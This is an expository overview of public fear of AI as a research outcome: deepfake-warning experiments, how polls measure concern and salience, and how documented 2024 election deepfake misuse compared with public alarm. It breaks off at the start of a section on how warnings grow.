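# Public Fear of AI as an Outcome: How It Is Measured, What It Does to Trust, and How It Affects Governance

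## What it means to treat fear of AI as an outcome

Researchers can study public fear of artificial intelligence as an outcome in its own right, with causes and effects that need not track how much harm AI has done. Most discussion treats the fear as a by-product of harm that AI does or looks likely to do.

One reason to treat fear of AI as an outcome is that reading about deepfakes can make people stop believing real videos, even if they have never seen a deepfake. Deepfakes are realistic images, videos or audio recordings made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments in which Americans who saw a short warning about deepfakes above a clip of a politician were more likely to call the clip fake, even when it was real. The warning did not make them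 better at telling real clips from fake ones. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had ever seen a deepfake, because the question might have made them suspicious, but probably few had. In an earlier study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, only 4.1% of participants had seen a widely viewed deepfake in which the comedian Jordan Peele impersonated Barack Obama.

Cases outside the laboratory look similar but are harder to interpret. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the technology, reports that when the Princess of Wales announced her cancer diagnosis by video in March 2024, theories that the video was a deepfake spread on social media. Some supporters of Donald Trump had suggested the same about the January 2021 video in which he conceded the presidential election. They had an obvious motive to disbelieve it, and nobody knows whether they would have found another excuse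 if they had never heard of deepfakes.

### How the question arose

The worry about deepfakes dates from the late 2010s. Peele made his Obama video with BuzzFeed in 2018 as a warning to the public, and it drew more than 8.4 million views. In June 2019 the US House intelligence committee held a hearing on deepfakes, where its chair, Adam Schiff, said that they could disrupt whole campaigns, including the presidential campaign. Not everyone was as worried. Jeffrey Westling's *Deception & Trust* (2019) ran on Techdirt under the label "don't-get-carried-away". Others saw a different danger. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) quotes a 2018 warning that people might "come to regard everything as deception".

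Ternovski and colleagues cite early experiments on political deepfakes that found no evidence that people believed them, and another that found them about as persuasive as false text. News coverage still emphasized the danger. A search of five popular American news sites in March 2021 returned 11,700 articles on deepfakes, 62.5% of them with words like "threat" or "danger". The results included many false positives, but the relevant articles were clearly alarming in tone, which led the three researchers to ask how the warnings were affecting readers.

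Alarm about AI grew before the 2024 elections, when more than two billion people in 50 countries could vote and tools such as ChatGPT and Midjourney had made convincing text and images easy to produce. According to *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025), the World Economic Forum named AI-generated political disinformation the top global risk for that year. Some academics had already called such fears overblown. By December 2025, the debate had turned to the effects of the alarm itself. *Real Danger or Moral Panic?* (2025), from CAIS, a German institute for internet research, presents the case that premature alarm about disinformation can undermine trust.

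*AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that AI's harm to politics and its harm to the economy have both entered Americans' ten greatest fears. The older worry about fake videos also persists. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, a campaign security expert told CBS News in *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*, "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything."

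### Misuse, coverage, fear and trust

Criminologists faced much the same problem decades ago. In *Fear of Crime in the United States*, Warr (2000) argues for treating crime and fear of crime as distinct social problems. Warr writes that for most of the field's history, many criminologists assumed that fear rises and falls with actual risk, so controlling crime would also control fear. In 1967, a presidential commission called fear the most damaging effect of violent crime, and later surveys showed that fear was far more common than victimization, often by orders of magnitude.

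Norman Dennis of the British think tank Civitas objected to this kind of separation in *Public Concern About Crime*. He argued that a government that sets out to reduce fear separately from crime has assumed the fear is disproportionate, whereas he believed the British public had grown used to threats that were really increasing. This is a fair objection to such a policy but a weak one to measuring fear separately, because Dennis could not have made his own claim without comparing fear with crime. The opposite pattern has appeared in the United States, where fear of crime has risen while crime has fallen, according to Popular Science's *What Americans fear most in 2025*.

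For AI there are four things to keep apart.

Misuse, the actual use of AI to deceive or harm people, is hard to count. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of what it checks. But fact-checkers choose what to check, so the figure doesn't measure how common fakes are in what people see, and Full Fact also asks how many of them do any harm.

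Coverage means news, official warnings and commentary about AI deception or danger, whether or not any misuse has occurred. Much early coverage of deepfakes was about things that had not happened. One analysis that Ternovski and colleagues cite found articles that imagined a deepfake of Vladimir Putin declaring war on Britain.

Strictly speaking, fear is an emotion. Warr distinguishes it from perceived risk, the belief that something is likely to happen, which he regards as a cause of fear. He and Mark Stafford found that fear of an offence depends on its perceived seriousness multiplied by its perceived likelihood, which is why Americans feared burglary more than murder. Surveys about AI seldom measure the emotion directly. They usually measure concern, which is what people report when asked whether AI worries them, or salience, which is how readily people name AI as an important problem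 without a prompt.

Trust is people's willingness to believe or rely on something, such as a video, a newspaper or an election result. Trust in recordings and reports can change through discernment, which is the ability to tell real items from fake ones, or through general disbelief, which is a greater readiness to call any item fake. General disbelief can lead people to reject authentic media, meaning real recordings and accurate reports.

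Treating fear of AI as an outcome does not imply that the fear is irrational. Warr points out that fear keeps animals alive and becomes a problem when it is out of proportion to the risk. Proportion is harder to judge for AI than for burglary because many of the dangers people fear from AI lie in the future. A low count of past misuse would not show that those fears are excessive.

### How one could lead to another

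Misuse of AI can lower trust directly, as when someone sees a fake, perhaps falls for it, and is warier afterwards. People may not need to be fooled for this to happen. *Face Deepfakes* cites Vaccari and Chadwick's finding that a deepfake can reduce trust in news among people it does not fully mislead.

Misuse of AI can also affect people indirectly, through news coverage and fear. When journalists report on a faked recording, readers who never heard it may begin to worry about being fooled and later doubt a real recording. A fake that reached a few thousand people could affect millions this way.

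News coverage can also cause the same fear without any misuse, as when an article describes a fake that someone might one day make.

News coverage of AI might reduce trust without frightening anyone. Tulin and colleagues draw on truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they are told until something makes them suspicious. Seeing what AI can do might be enough to make them suspicious, so the researchers tested a video about AI art alongside one about political disinformation. If they are right about the mechanism, a fall in trust after a news story does not prove that the story scared people.

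Distrust may also come first, making people quicker to suspect that a source's post is fake. Mohamed analysed comments on a cloned recording of Sudan's military leader, posted during the civil war. Most commenters rejected the post, but only about a tenth of their reasons concerned AI, while 37% concerned distrust of the person who had posted it.

### The question to answer

The question, then, is what coverage does to trust when misuse stays fixed. Write T(c, m) for the average level of trust when coverage is at level c and misuse at level m. The effect of raising coverage from c₀ to c₁ is

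T(c₁, m) − T(c₀, m).

This comparison is rarely possible from ordinary observation. Heavy coverage tends to follow an incident, so comparing trust before and after measures T(c₁, m₁) − T(c₀, m₀), where both c and m have changed.

The level of misuse can be held fixed at any value, and the answer may depend on which value. Ternovski and colleagues ran their experiments in 2020, when political deepfakes were fairly uncommon. They thought repeated exposure to fakes might weaken the effect they found, so their estimates may not hold in 2026.

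Whether a loss of trust is bad also depends on how common misuse is. Suppose 2 clips in every 100 are fake, and a warning makes viewers ten percentage points more likely to reject any clip. On average, a viewer who watches all 100 will reject 0.2 more fakes and 9.8 more real clips. If 50 of the 100 were fake, the same viewer would reject five more fakes and five more real clips.

### What each kind of study can show

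A single survey can show that fear and distrust occur together in the same people, but not why. In the Chapman University survey of American fears, people who use AI a lot worry about it less, but the Marketplace reporter David Brancaccio said he could not tell from the data whether familiarity breeds trust or whether technology enthusiasts are optimists to begin with. Research on trust in news has had the same problem for years. Holtrup et al. (2023), in *The reciprocal effects of perceived accuracy and trust in news media*, complain of a "plethora" of correlates of trust that could be either its causes or its consequences.

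Asking new respondents the same questions every year shows whether a country has changed, but not whether any particular person has. Tracking individuals requires a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly. *Re-assessing the Dynamics of News Use and Trust* uses a panel of 1,294 people, surveyed four times around the 2022 French election. Its statistical model separates stable differences between people, such as one person always being more trusting than another, from each person's changes relative to their own usual level. Applied to AI, the method would test whether someone who is more afraid than usual in March is less trusting than usual in June. Even a panel would not prove that one change caused the other, because something else, such as a political scandal, could make the same person both more afraid and less trusting.

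Survey experiments deal with that problem by randomly assigning respondents to different messages. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, including their past distrust and the amount of misuse around them, so any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the message. This design comes closest to answering the question above, but only under narrow conditions. In Ternovski and colleagues' experiments, the warning appeared directly above the video, whereas a newspaper reader might not see a relevant clip for weeks. The researchers do not know how fast the effect fades or how repeated warnings affect people, such as heavy news consumers. Repetition could make the real effect larger than the measured one.

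A field experiment also assigns people to groups at random, but it measures their behaviour in ordinary life as well. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports one run with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, in which 17,199 readers took one of two picture quizzes in early 2025. One group had to pick out AI-generated images and got 28% of answers correct. The comparison group had to name the countries where real photographs were taken and got 88.4% correct. Readers who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every news source they were asked about, including the Süddeutsche itself. Yet they visited its pages 2.5% more than the comparison group over the next three days, and five months later they were about one percentage point more likely to have kept their subscriptions. A questionnaire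 alone would have recorded the loss of trust but not these changes in behaviour.

That result has limits. About 94% of the participants were subscribers, whose trust in the newspaper was already near the top of the scale, and a quiz from a newspaper they like is a mild warning. The extra visits had fallen by more than half by the third week. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different and much smaller sample, found no difference in concern or trust between the groups.

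### How to read the size of an effect

Researchers describe these effects in percentage points or standard deviations. An effect in percentage points is the difference between two percentages. In one of Ternovski and colleagues' experiments, 24.2% of people who watched a real clip of the Republican politician Mitt Romney without a warning agreed that it was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those who received a warning. The effect is 10.4 percentage points, which sounds much larger when stated as a 43% relative increase.

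For answers on a scale, researchers often divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary:

effect = (average with the message − average without it) / standard deviation.

The Romney warning raised viewers' suspicion by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.2 standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If answers follow a bell curve, the average warned viewer was more suspicious than about 58% of unwarned viewers. An effect classed as small can still go with one more viewer in ten calling a real video fake.

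The measure can also exaggerate an effect. In the Süddeutsche experiment, concern about misinformation rose by 0.31 standard deviations, more than the Romney effect, but this was only 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Readers' average was already about 5.6, so answers varied little, and dividing by a small standard deviation made the change look bigger. Trust in the newspaper fell by just 0.02 points on a scale that ends at 3, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Campante and colleagues could distinguish this drop from zero because they had more than 17,000 respondents. With a few hundred, as in many survey experiments, they would almost certainly have missed it.

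## How public fear of AI is measured

Estimates of how many Americans fear AI run from 1% to 73%, depending on the question. In September 2026, 73% of the adults surveyed for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. That month, 1% of respondents in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series named computers or technology as the country's biggest problem. Both figures can be right because "fear of AI" covers several attitudes, and one person can hold them in almost any combination.

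### Five kinds of question

The Chapman University Survey of American Fears comes closest to asking about the emotion. It gives people a long list of dangers and asks, "How afraid are you of the following?", with answers from "not afraid" to "very afraid". The answers are useful for comparing fears, such as whether AI frightens people more than illness or war. They don't show how often people feel afraid, since someone who hasn't thought about AI for months can still tick "very afraid".

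In *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The answer compares a person's concern with their own excitement, so a mildly uneasy person who sees no benefit in AI is counted in the same group as a terrified one. Pew has asked the question every year since 2021, which makes it the best American guide to changes in the general mood.

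A belief that harm is likely is also distinct, and the nearest common survey question is about work. Pew asks whether artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the US over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in August 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series run with Bentley University, reports that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years. These questions measure perceived likelihood but not seriousness, the other half of Warr and Stafford's formula for fear of crime. Respondents also don't give a probability or say whether their own job is at risk. A retired person, for example, could expect millions of job losses without being afraid.

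Quinnipiac's question about survival mixes concern with likelihood. Respondents said how concerned they were that future AI systems could "potentially" threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent answered "very concerned", which someone could reasonably do even if they put the chance at one in a hundred. The 73% figure therefore doesn't show how many Americans expect a catastrophe.

Pollsters measure expected net harm by asking whether AI does more harm than good. This question is best for measuring people's overall judgment of AI, because they have to consider its benefits as well as its harms. It is a poor measure of specific fears. For example, a patient whose illness was diagnosed with the help of AI may think AI does more good than harm and still fear its effect on elections.

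The standard American measure of salience is a question that Gallup (2026) asks by telephone, without offering a list of answers: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The answers show what is on people's minds, which helps predict what politicians will hear about and what might decide a vote. They don't show how worried people would be if asked about AI.

Whether a poll counts someone as afraid of AI can depend on which question it asks. A software developer, for example, might expect AI to destroy jobs but feel more excited than concerned about it, think it does more good than harm, and name housing costs as the country's biggest problem.

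### What anxiety scales add

Psychologists usually combine several questions into a scale, because the effects of wording and passing moods partly cancel out across them. Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang built one of the first scales for fear of AI in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2019). Its 21 statements fall into four groups: the strain of learning to use AI, losing work to it, AI being misused or getting out of control, and unease at humanlike machines.

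A single poll question does not capture such differences. Two people can have the same total score even though one dreads a training course and the other dreads a robot uprising, and these fears would call for different responses.

Wang and Wang tested the scale on 301 people. They checked that each person gave similar answers to statements in the same group (reliability), that the groups were distinct enough to count as separate anxieties (discriminant validity), and that scores related as expected to people's motivation to learn about AI.

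The gain in reliability is easy to calculate. If a scale has k statements and the average correlation between any two of them is r, its reliability is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With an average correlation of 0.4 between statements, a single statement has a reliability of 0.4 and a five-statement scale has a reliability of 0.77. In experiments on alarm, random error in the answers shrinks the observed effect to roughly the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If a warning actually raised anxiety by 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would observe an increase of about 0.13 on average with the single statement and about 0.18 with the five-statement scale.

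Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues introduced a shorter scale in *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They gave its five statements to 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the UK. In all three samples, the answers fell into two clusters, acceptance and fear. German and Chinese participants who scored higher on fear were less willing to use products such as self-driving cars and Siri, which the researchers took as evidence that the scale was valid.

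But its fear cluster combines "I fear artificial intelligence" with predictions that AI will destroy humankind and cause many job losses. The three statements may correlate, but only the first describes an emotion, and a rise in the score could mean that people had become more pessimistic about the job market. The validation is also limited, because stated willingness to use a product is itself a questionnaire answer and none of these samples represents a national population. The scales are useful for comparing groups in an experiment or finding out which anxieties occur together. Opinion polls are the only real source for the level of fear in a whole country and how it changes over the years.

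### A jump in 2023, then a split by age

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew's results by year and age. All figures in the table are percentages of US adults or of the age group.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Ages 18–29, more concerned | Ages 50–64, more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
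| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in less than eight months, between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. The share of people who were mainly concerned rose 14 points, while the share who were equally concerned and excited fell 10 points and the share who were mainly excited fell 5. On balance, more of the change came from people with mixed feelings than from enthusiasts.

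Pew changed the question slightly after the first survey. The 2021 version first explained that AI programs "are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", and it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" where later versions say "artificial intelligence (AI)". The change can't explain the jump, since the new wording was already in use in December 2022. Pew also began adding some telephone interviews to its online panel after June 2024, but the figures show no visible break at that point.

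Since 2023 the total has stayed between 50% and 52%. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the earlier surveys were about as precise, the margin of error on a difference between two years is about 2.5 points (1.8 × √2). So we can't tell from Pew's figures whether Americans as a whole became more or less concerned over those three years.

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 but fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park point out that concern is now a majority view in the younger group for the first time. The drop in the older group got much less attention. Margins of error are wider for single age groups than for the whole sample, but both changes are large and fairly steady from year to year.

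These changes in age groups don't necessarily mean that individuals changed their minds, because the groups' members also changed. Someone who was 28 in 2023 had left the youngest group by 2026, and someone who was 16 had entered it. Part of the rise among the under-30s could come from people entering the group who were more worried than those leaving it.

The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The eight-point rise in the last year is more than chance would usually produce, even in a sample of 1,000. Pew's results changed little over the same years, so conclusions about whether the public has become more or less alarmed depend on which series is used.

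People may have found uses for chatbots in 2024 and changed their judgment of AI without becoming happier about its spread. That would fit both series, but nobody has tested it. The share who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, yet Gallup found attitudes worse at the end of that period, so familiarity is not enough to reassure people. The two organizations agree on young adults. In Gallup's data, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

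### How a middle answer changes the result

Polls differ on whether a majority of Americans think AI does more harm than good. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 53% expected more harm, 34% expected more good and 13% had no opinion. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 39% saw more harm, 9% saw more good and 52% said that AI does equal amounts of each.

The obvious difference is that Gallup offers "equal amounts" as an answer and Quinnipiac doesn't. Suppose for a moment that the two polls were otherwise identical. Then taking away the middle answer would have forced Gallup's 52% to go somewhere, and the Quinnipiac figures show where:

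- 53 − 39 = 14 points to "more harm"
- 34 − 9 = 25 points to "more good"
- the remaining 13 points to no opinion.

On this assumption, people in the middle lean towards good by nearly two to one. Offering a middle answer lowers the share who see more harm from 53% to 39%, but widens the lead of "harm" over "good" from 19 points to 30. Which poll looks more alarming therefore depends on whether the share or the lead is reported.

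The assumption is almost certainly wrong, because Gallup asks about society in general, while Quinnipiac asks about people's "day-to-day lives". Many people might think that AI harms society through fake news and lost jobs but helps them personally with homework or email. If so, some of the extra "good" answers in Quinnipiac's poll come from the subject of the question, not from the missing middle option. The two published percentages can't separate these effects. A pollster would have to ask everyone in one sample about the same thing and offer the middle answer to a randomly chosen half.

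For now, the only safe comparisons are between years within the same survey series. Quinnipiac reported that its figures had changed little since March 2026, and that finding holds even if the question wording makes all of the figures too high or too low.

The answers a poll offers also limit how well it can show what people fear. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers to humanity concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Much of what polls record as fear of AI therefore seems to be fear of other people. But people who worried about both had to pick one, so the 33% doesn't include everyone who worries about autonomous AI.

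### AI against other problems

Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, AI looked like a fairly big issue in one poll and almost no issue in others. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. It interviewed 1,119 adults on October 8–12, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. 85% counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care, 64% for the war in Iran and 35% for AI.

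These percentages add up to 337, so respondents rated more than three of the five issues among the most important on average. Because they could choose any number of issues, they had little reason to leave out one they cared about only slightly.

The *June 2026 Voter Omnibus* (2026) from the polling firm Echelon Insights limited voters to two choices. They saw 16 issues, including AI, in random order and had to choose the biggest one facing the country, then the second biggest. AI was the first choice of 1% and the first or second choice of 4%. The same question in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus* (2026) gave 2% and 4%.

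| How people answered | Cost of living | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Could count any number of issues as most important (AP-NORC, October) | 84% | 35% |
| Chose two from a list (Echelon Insights, June) | 46% | 4% |
| Chose one from a list (Echelon Insights, June) | 29% | 1% |
| Named a problem without a list (Gallup, September) | 13% | 1% |

Many Americans count AI as an important issue, but very few put it first. The table suggests that this is why AI scores low in open questions, rather than the usual explanation that it doesn't come to mind. When voters saw "artificial intelligence" on a list but could choose only one issue, hardly any more of them chose it than volunteered it to Gallup. It did far better only when voters didn't have to choose between it and the cost of living. The polls differ in date and population, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 1% and 35% is too large for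 those differences to matter much.

Open questions are harder to interpret because researchers must sort the answers into categories, which may not include one for AI. Gallup has no AI category, and its nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", could also include complaints about smartphones or social media. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters an open question on October 10–12 and sorted the answers into 17 named categories, none of them for AI or technology, with only 2% of answers under "other".

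Surveys can also count fear of AI as concern about something else. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* reports that many people connect data centers with higher electricity bills and a higher cost of living. If one of them named the electric bill as the biggest problem, the survey would probably count that as a cost-of-living answer. In a Gallup survey that EconoTimes cites, 30% of registered voters rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, a surprising number next to 1% for technology.

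Few people worried about AI's effect on jobs could have been counted under unemployment instead of technology, because only 1% of people in Gallup's September survey named unemployment. Even if all of them had AI in mind, adding them to the technology category would bring its total to only about 2%. The cost-of-living category could include more people worried about AI, since 13% named it.

Splitting one worry among many categories can push it down a ranking too. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a survey of the public's priorities for the coming year, 37% of people mentioned at least one political issue, but no single one made the top ten. Worries about AI could fall in the rankings the same way if coders filed deepfakes under the media, chatbots under education and layoffs under the economy.

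### Why monthly movements mean little

Gallup's technology category went from under 0.5% in July 2026 to 1% in August and stayed there in September. It would be easy to write that salience had doubled over the summer. The standard error shows why that would be a mistake. For a share p in a random sample of n people it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a share of 1% in a sample of 1,000 people, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to nearly 2%. A comparison of two months includes the sampling error of both, so even a rise from 1% to 2% would fall just within the range that chance produces about 95% of the time when the true share has not changed.

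Polls are less precise than this formula implies because pollsters give some respondents extra weight to match the population. Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July and reported a margin of error of 4 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.8. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 600, and the standard error for an answer given by 1% of respondents is about 0.4 points instead of 0.3.

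Rounding also exaggerates small differences. Gallup prints an asterisk for anything below 0.5%, so in a sample of 1,000, four people are reported as an asterisk and five as 1%. July's asterisk represented about three people out of 1,200.

In a separate Gallup release, the readings from November 2025 to May 2026 were an asterisk in every month except December and April, when they were 1%. Including the later months, four of the eleven readings were 1%. If exactly 0.4% of Americans had given this answer all along, and Gallup had interviewed 1,000 people each month, about four readings of 1% would be expected. The series could therefore have occurred without any change in public opinion.

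Salience can change fast enough for a monthly poll to detect. According to Gallup, almost nobody named war in the Middle East in February 2026, but 5% did in March and 8% in April. AI is named so rarely that combining a year of surveys makes more sense. Twelve monthly surveys of 1,000 people each would reduce the standard error on a 1% answer to about 0.1 points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% between one year and the next.

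### Other countries

In spring 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement, and reported the results in *How People Around the World View AI*. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. The American figures in this section therefore describe one of the most worried countries in the survey and are a bad basis for claims about the public in general.

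Despite South Korea's low figure, most of its people have mixed feelings rather than enthusiasm, as no more than about three in ten people in any country said they were mainly excited. South Korea might have ranked quite differently if the question had offered no middle answer. Translation adds some uncertainty, because the word for "concerned" may be stronger in one language than another. Changes within a country are therefore safer to interpret than small gaps between countries.

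Salience is even harder to compare across countries. In Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), adults in 107 countries named their own country's most pressing problem, and the main answers were the economy, work, governance and safety. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country between March and October 2025. A sample of that size is large enough to rank the economy against crime, but it would be far too small to distinguish a country where 0.5% of people named AI from one where 1% did.

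Local problems also affect the answers. Politics ranked first in the United States and just eight other countries. Only Taiwan, which is under growing pressure from China, had a clearly higher share of people naming politics than the United States did. AI might rank low in a country because few people there worry about it, or because a war or a political crisis comes to mind first. Pollsters can find out which only by asking about AI directly.

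## Whether the fear follows misuse or news coverage

Fear of AI deception in the 2024 elections was out of proportion to the documented deception. It is much harder to show that news coverage caused the fear. Most of the evidence is correlational, and when attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, the results of one of the main American polls on AI hardly changed.

### The record for 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's tracker of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sort the cases by whether someone meant to deceive. For each deceptive case, they also estimate what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

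Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read out messages he typed, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters so that the government could not punish real ones. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces. The remaining 35 were deceptive political content, in the biggest election year in history.

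Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the tracker turned out to show a hired actor and involve no AI.

Most fakes that year were "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary editing or by taking real footage out of context. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in its collection of false claims about the US election. In Bangladesh, the ratio of cheap fakes to AI content was more than 20 to 1.

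The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only cases that spread widely. It confirmed 16 in the British general election of July 2024 and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, and found no evidence that AI content had changed a result. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its apps during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, but the independent counts were also low.

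The best-known American case was a phone call in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician from New Orleans made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. PolitiFact says the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the main false stories in the campaign's last weeks were about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either.

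All of these counts miss fakes that nobody noticed. WIRED's tracker covered known cases, and a case usually becomes known because a journalist or fact-checker writes about it. The measure of misuse therefore depends partly on news coverage, and it will be too low in countries with few reporters. The counts also don't measure how many people saw each fake. Still, the errors would have to be enormous to change the general picture. If the tracker missed nine out of every ten deceptive cases, the true total would be about 350 worldwide.

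### Elections since 2024

The record for 2025 consists mostly of single incidents. The most serious was probably a fake news bulletin that circulated in Ireland in the last days before October's presidential election. It imitated the national broadcaster RTÉ and appeared to show the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won easily. In New York's mayoral race the same month, Andrew Cuomo's campaign posted and then deleted an AI-made advertisement in which criminals endorsed his rival Zohran Mamdani. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, preparing for the midterms, released an AI-made video of Chuck Schumer saying a sentence he had actually said to a reporter.

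Only the Irish video relied on viewers not knowing it was fake. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) distinguishes hidden uses of AI from obvious ones, and promotional uses from derogatory ones. It reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to choose obvious or promotional uses because these carry less legal and reputational risk. A tracker that counts only deceptive uses will miss much of what campaigns do with AI.

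The gap between fear and misuse was wide in 2024, but nobody can say with confidence how wide it is now, because no count comparable with Kapoor and Narayanan's seems to be available yet for the US midterms of November 2026. A new count matters because fakes have become much better and easier to make since 2024, and there are signs that they have also become more common. The share of AI-generated falsehoods in Full Fact's work was nearly a quarter in 2026, far above Meta's 1% for 2024, although the two organizations were not counting the same thing. In March 2026, 28% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it. Most of those videos may have been harmless, but the result suggests that being fooled by AI is now common.

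### What predicts concern

If misuse caused the fear, people who had encountered more misuse should be more afraid, and fear should have risen when misuse did. The timing does not fit this explanation well. Most of the rise in general concern about AI in Pew's figures came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT and before the 2024 elections. Concern then stayed flat through the election year.

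Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 American adults for *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*. Four out of five were at least somewhat worried about AI's role in election misinformation. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E were neither more nor less worried than others, regardless of their education or whether they worked in science or technology. Concern was more closely linked to news consumption, particularly television news. The journal received the paper in mid-August 2024, so respondents could not have been reacting to events in the last months of the campaign.

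The link between television news and concern about AI is weak evidence that fear follows coverage. Worried people may watch more news about AI, and television viewers differ from other people in age and many other ways. When Yan and colleagues split the sample by age, 88% of 18- to 24-year-olds who got AI news from television were concerned, compared with 79% of those who did not. Chance could easily produce that gap in so small a group (p = 0.41). Among 25- to 34-year-olds, the figures were 81% and 80%. So the link does not show up reliably among young adults.

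Yan and colleagues asked how concerned people were that AI "could be used" to spread misinformation during the campaign, so the answers don't show how many people thought this had happened or would happen.

Another predictor of seeing misinformation as dangerous is the belief that other people are easier to fool than oneself, which psychologists call third-person perception. In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi (2023) report two surveys in Britain and two in the United States, each with about 300 people. This belief was the strongest and most reliable of the predictors they compared, which included dislike of new technology and general sensitivity to threats. The effect was greater for beliefs about distant strangers than for beliefs about friends and family.

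Altay and Acerbi asked about misinformation in general, but polls on AI show a similar pattern. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 56% of Americans were confident that they could tell a real recording from an AI fake. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete.

Many people who consider themselves unusually hard to fool may be right, and they can worry about strangers who fall for fakes without contradicting themselves. But at most half of the population can be harder to fool than the median person, so a country where nearly everyone feels unusually hard to fool will overestimate the danger. Third-person perception explains who worries better than it explains why worry rose in 2023, because there is no reason to think that people suddenly began to see each other as more gullible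 that year.

Fear of AI also increasingly depends on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Both groups live in the same country with the same amount of AI misuse, so misuse alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. The two groups may follow different news or respond differently to the same news, perhaps because of who is in power or which politicians are close to the AI companies.

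### How a warning grows

Risk researchers have two established explanations for how widespread fear can arise after a small event, or without any event. Neither comes from research on AI.

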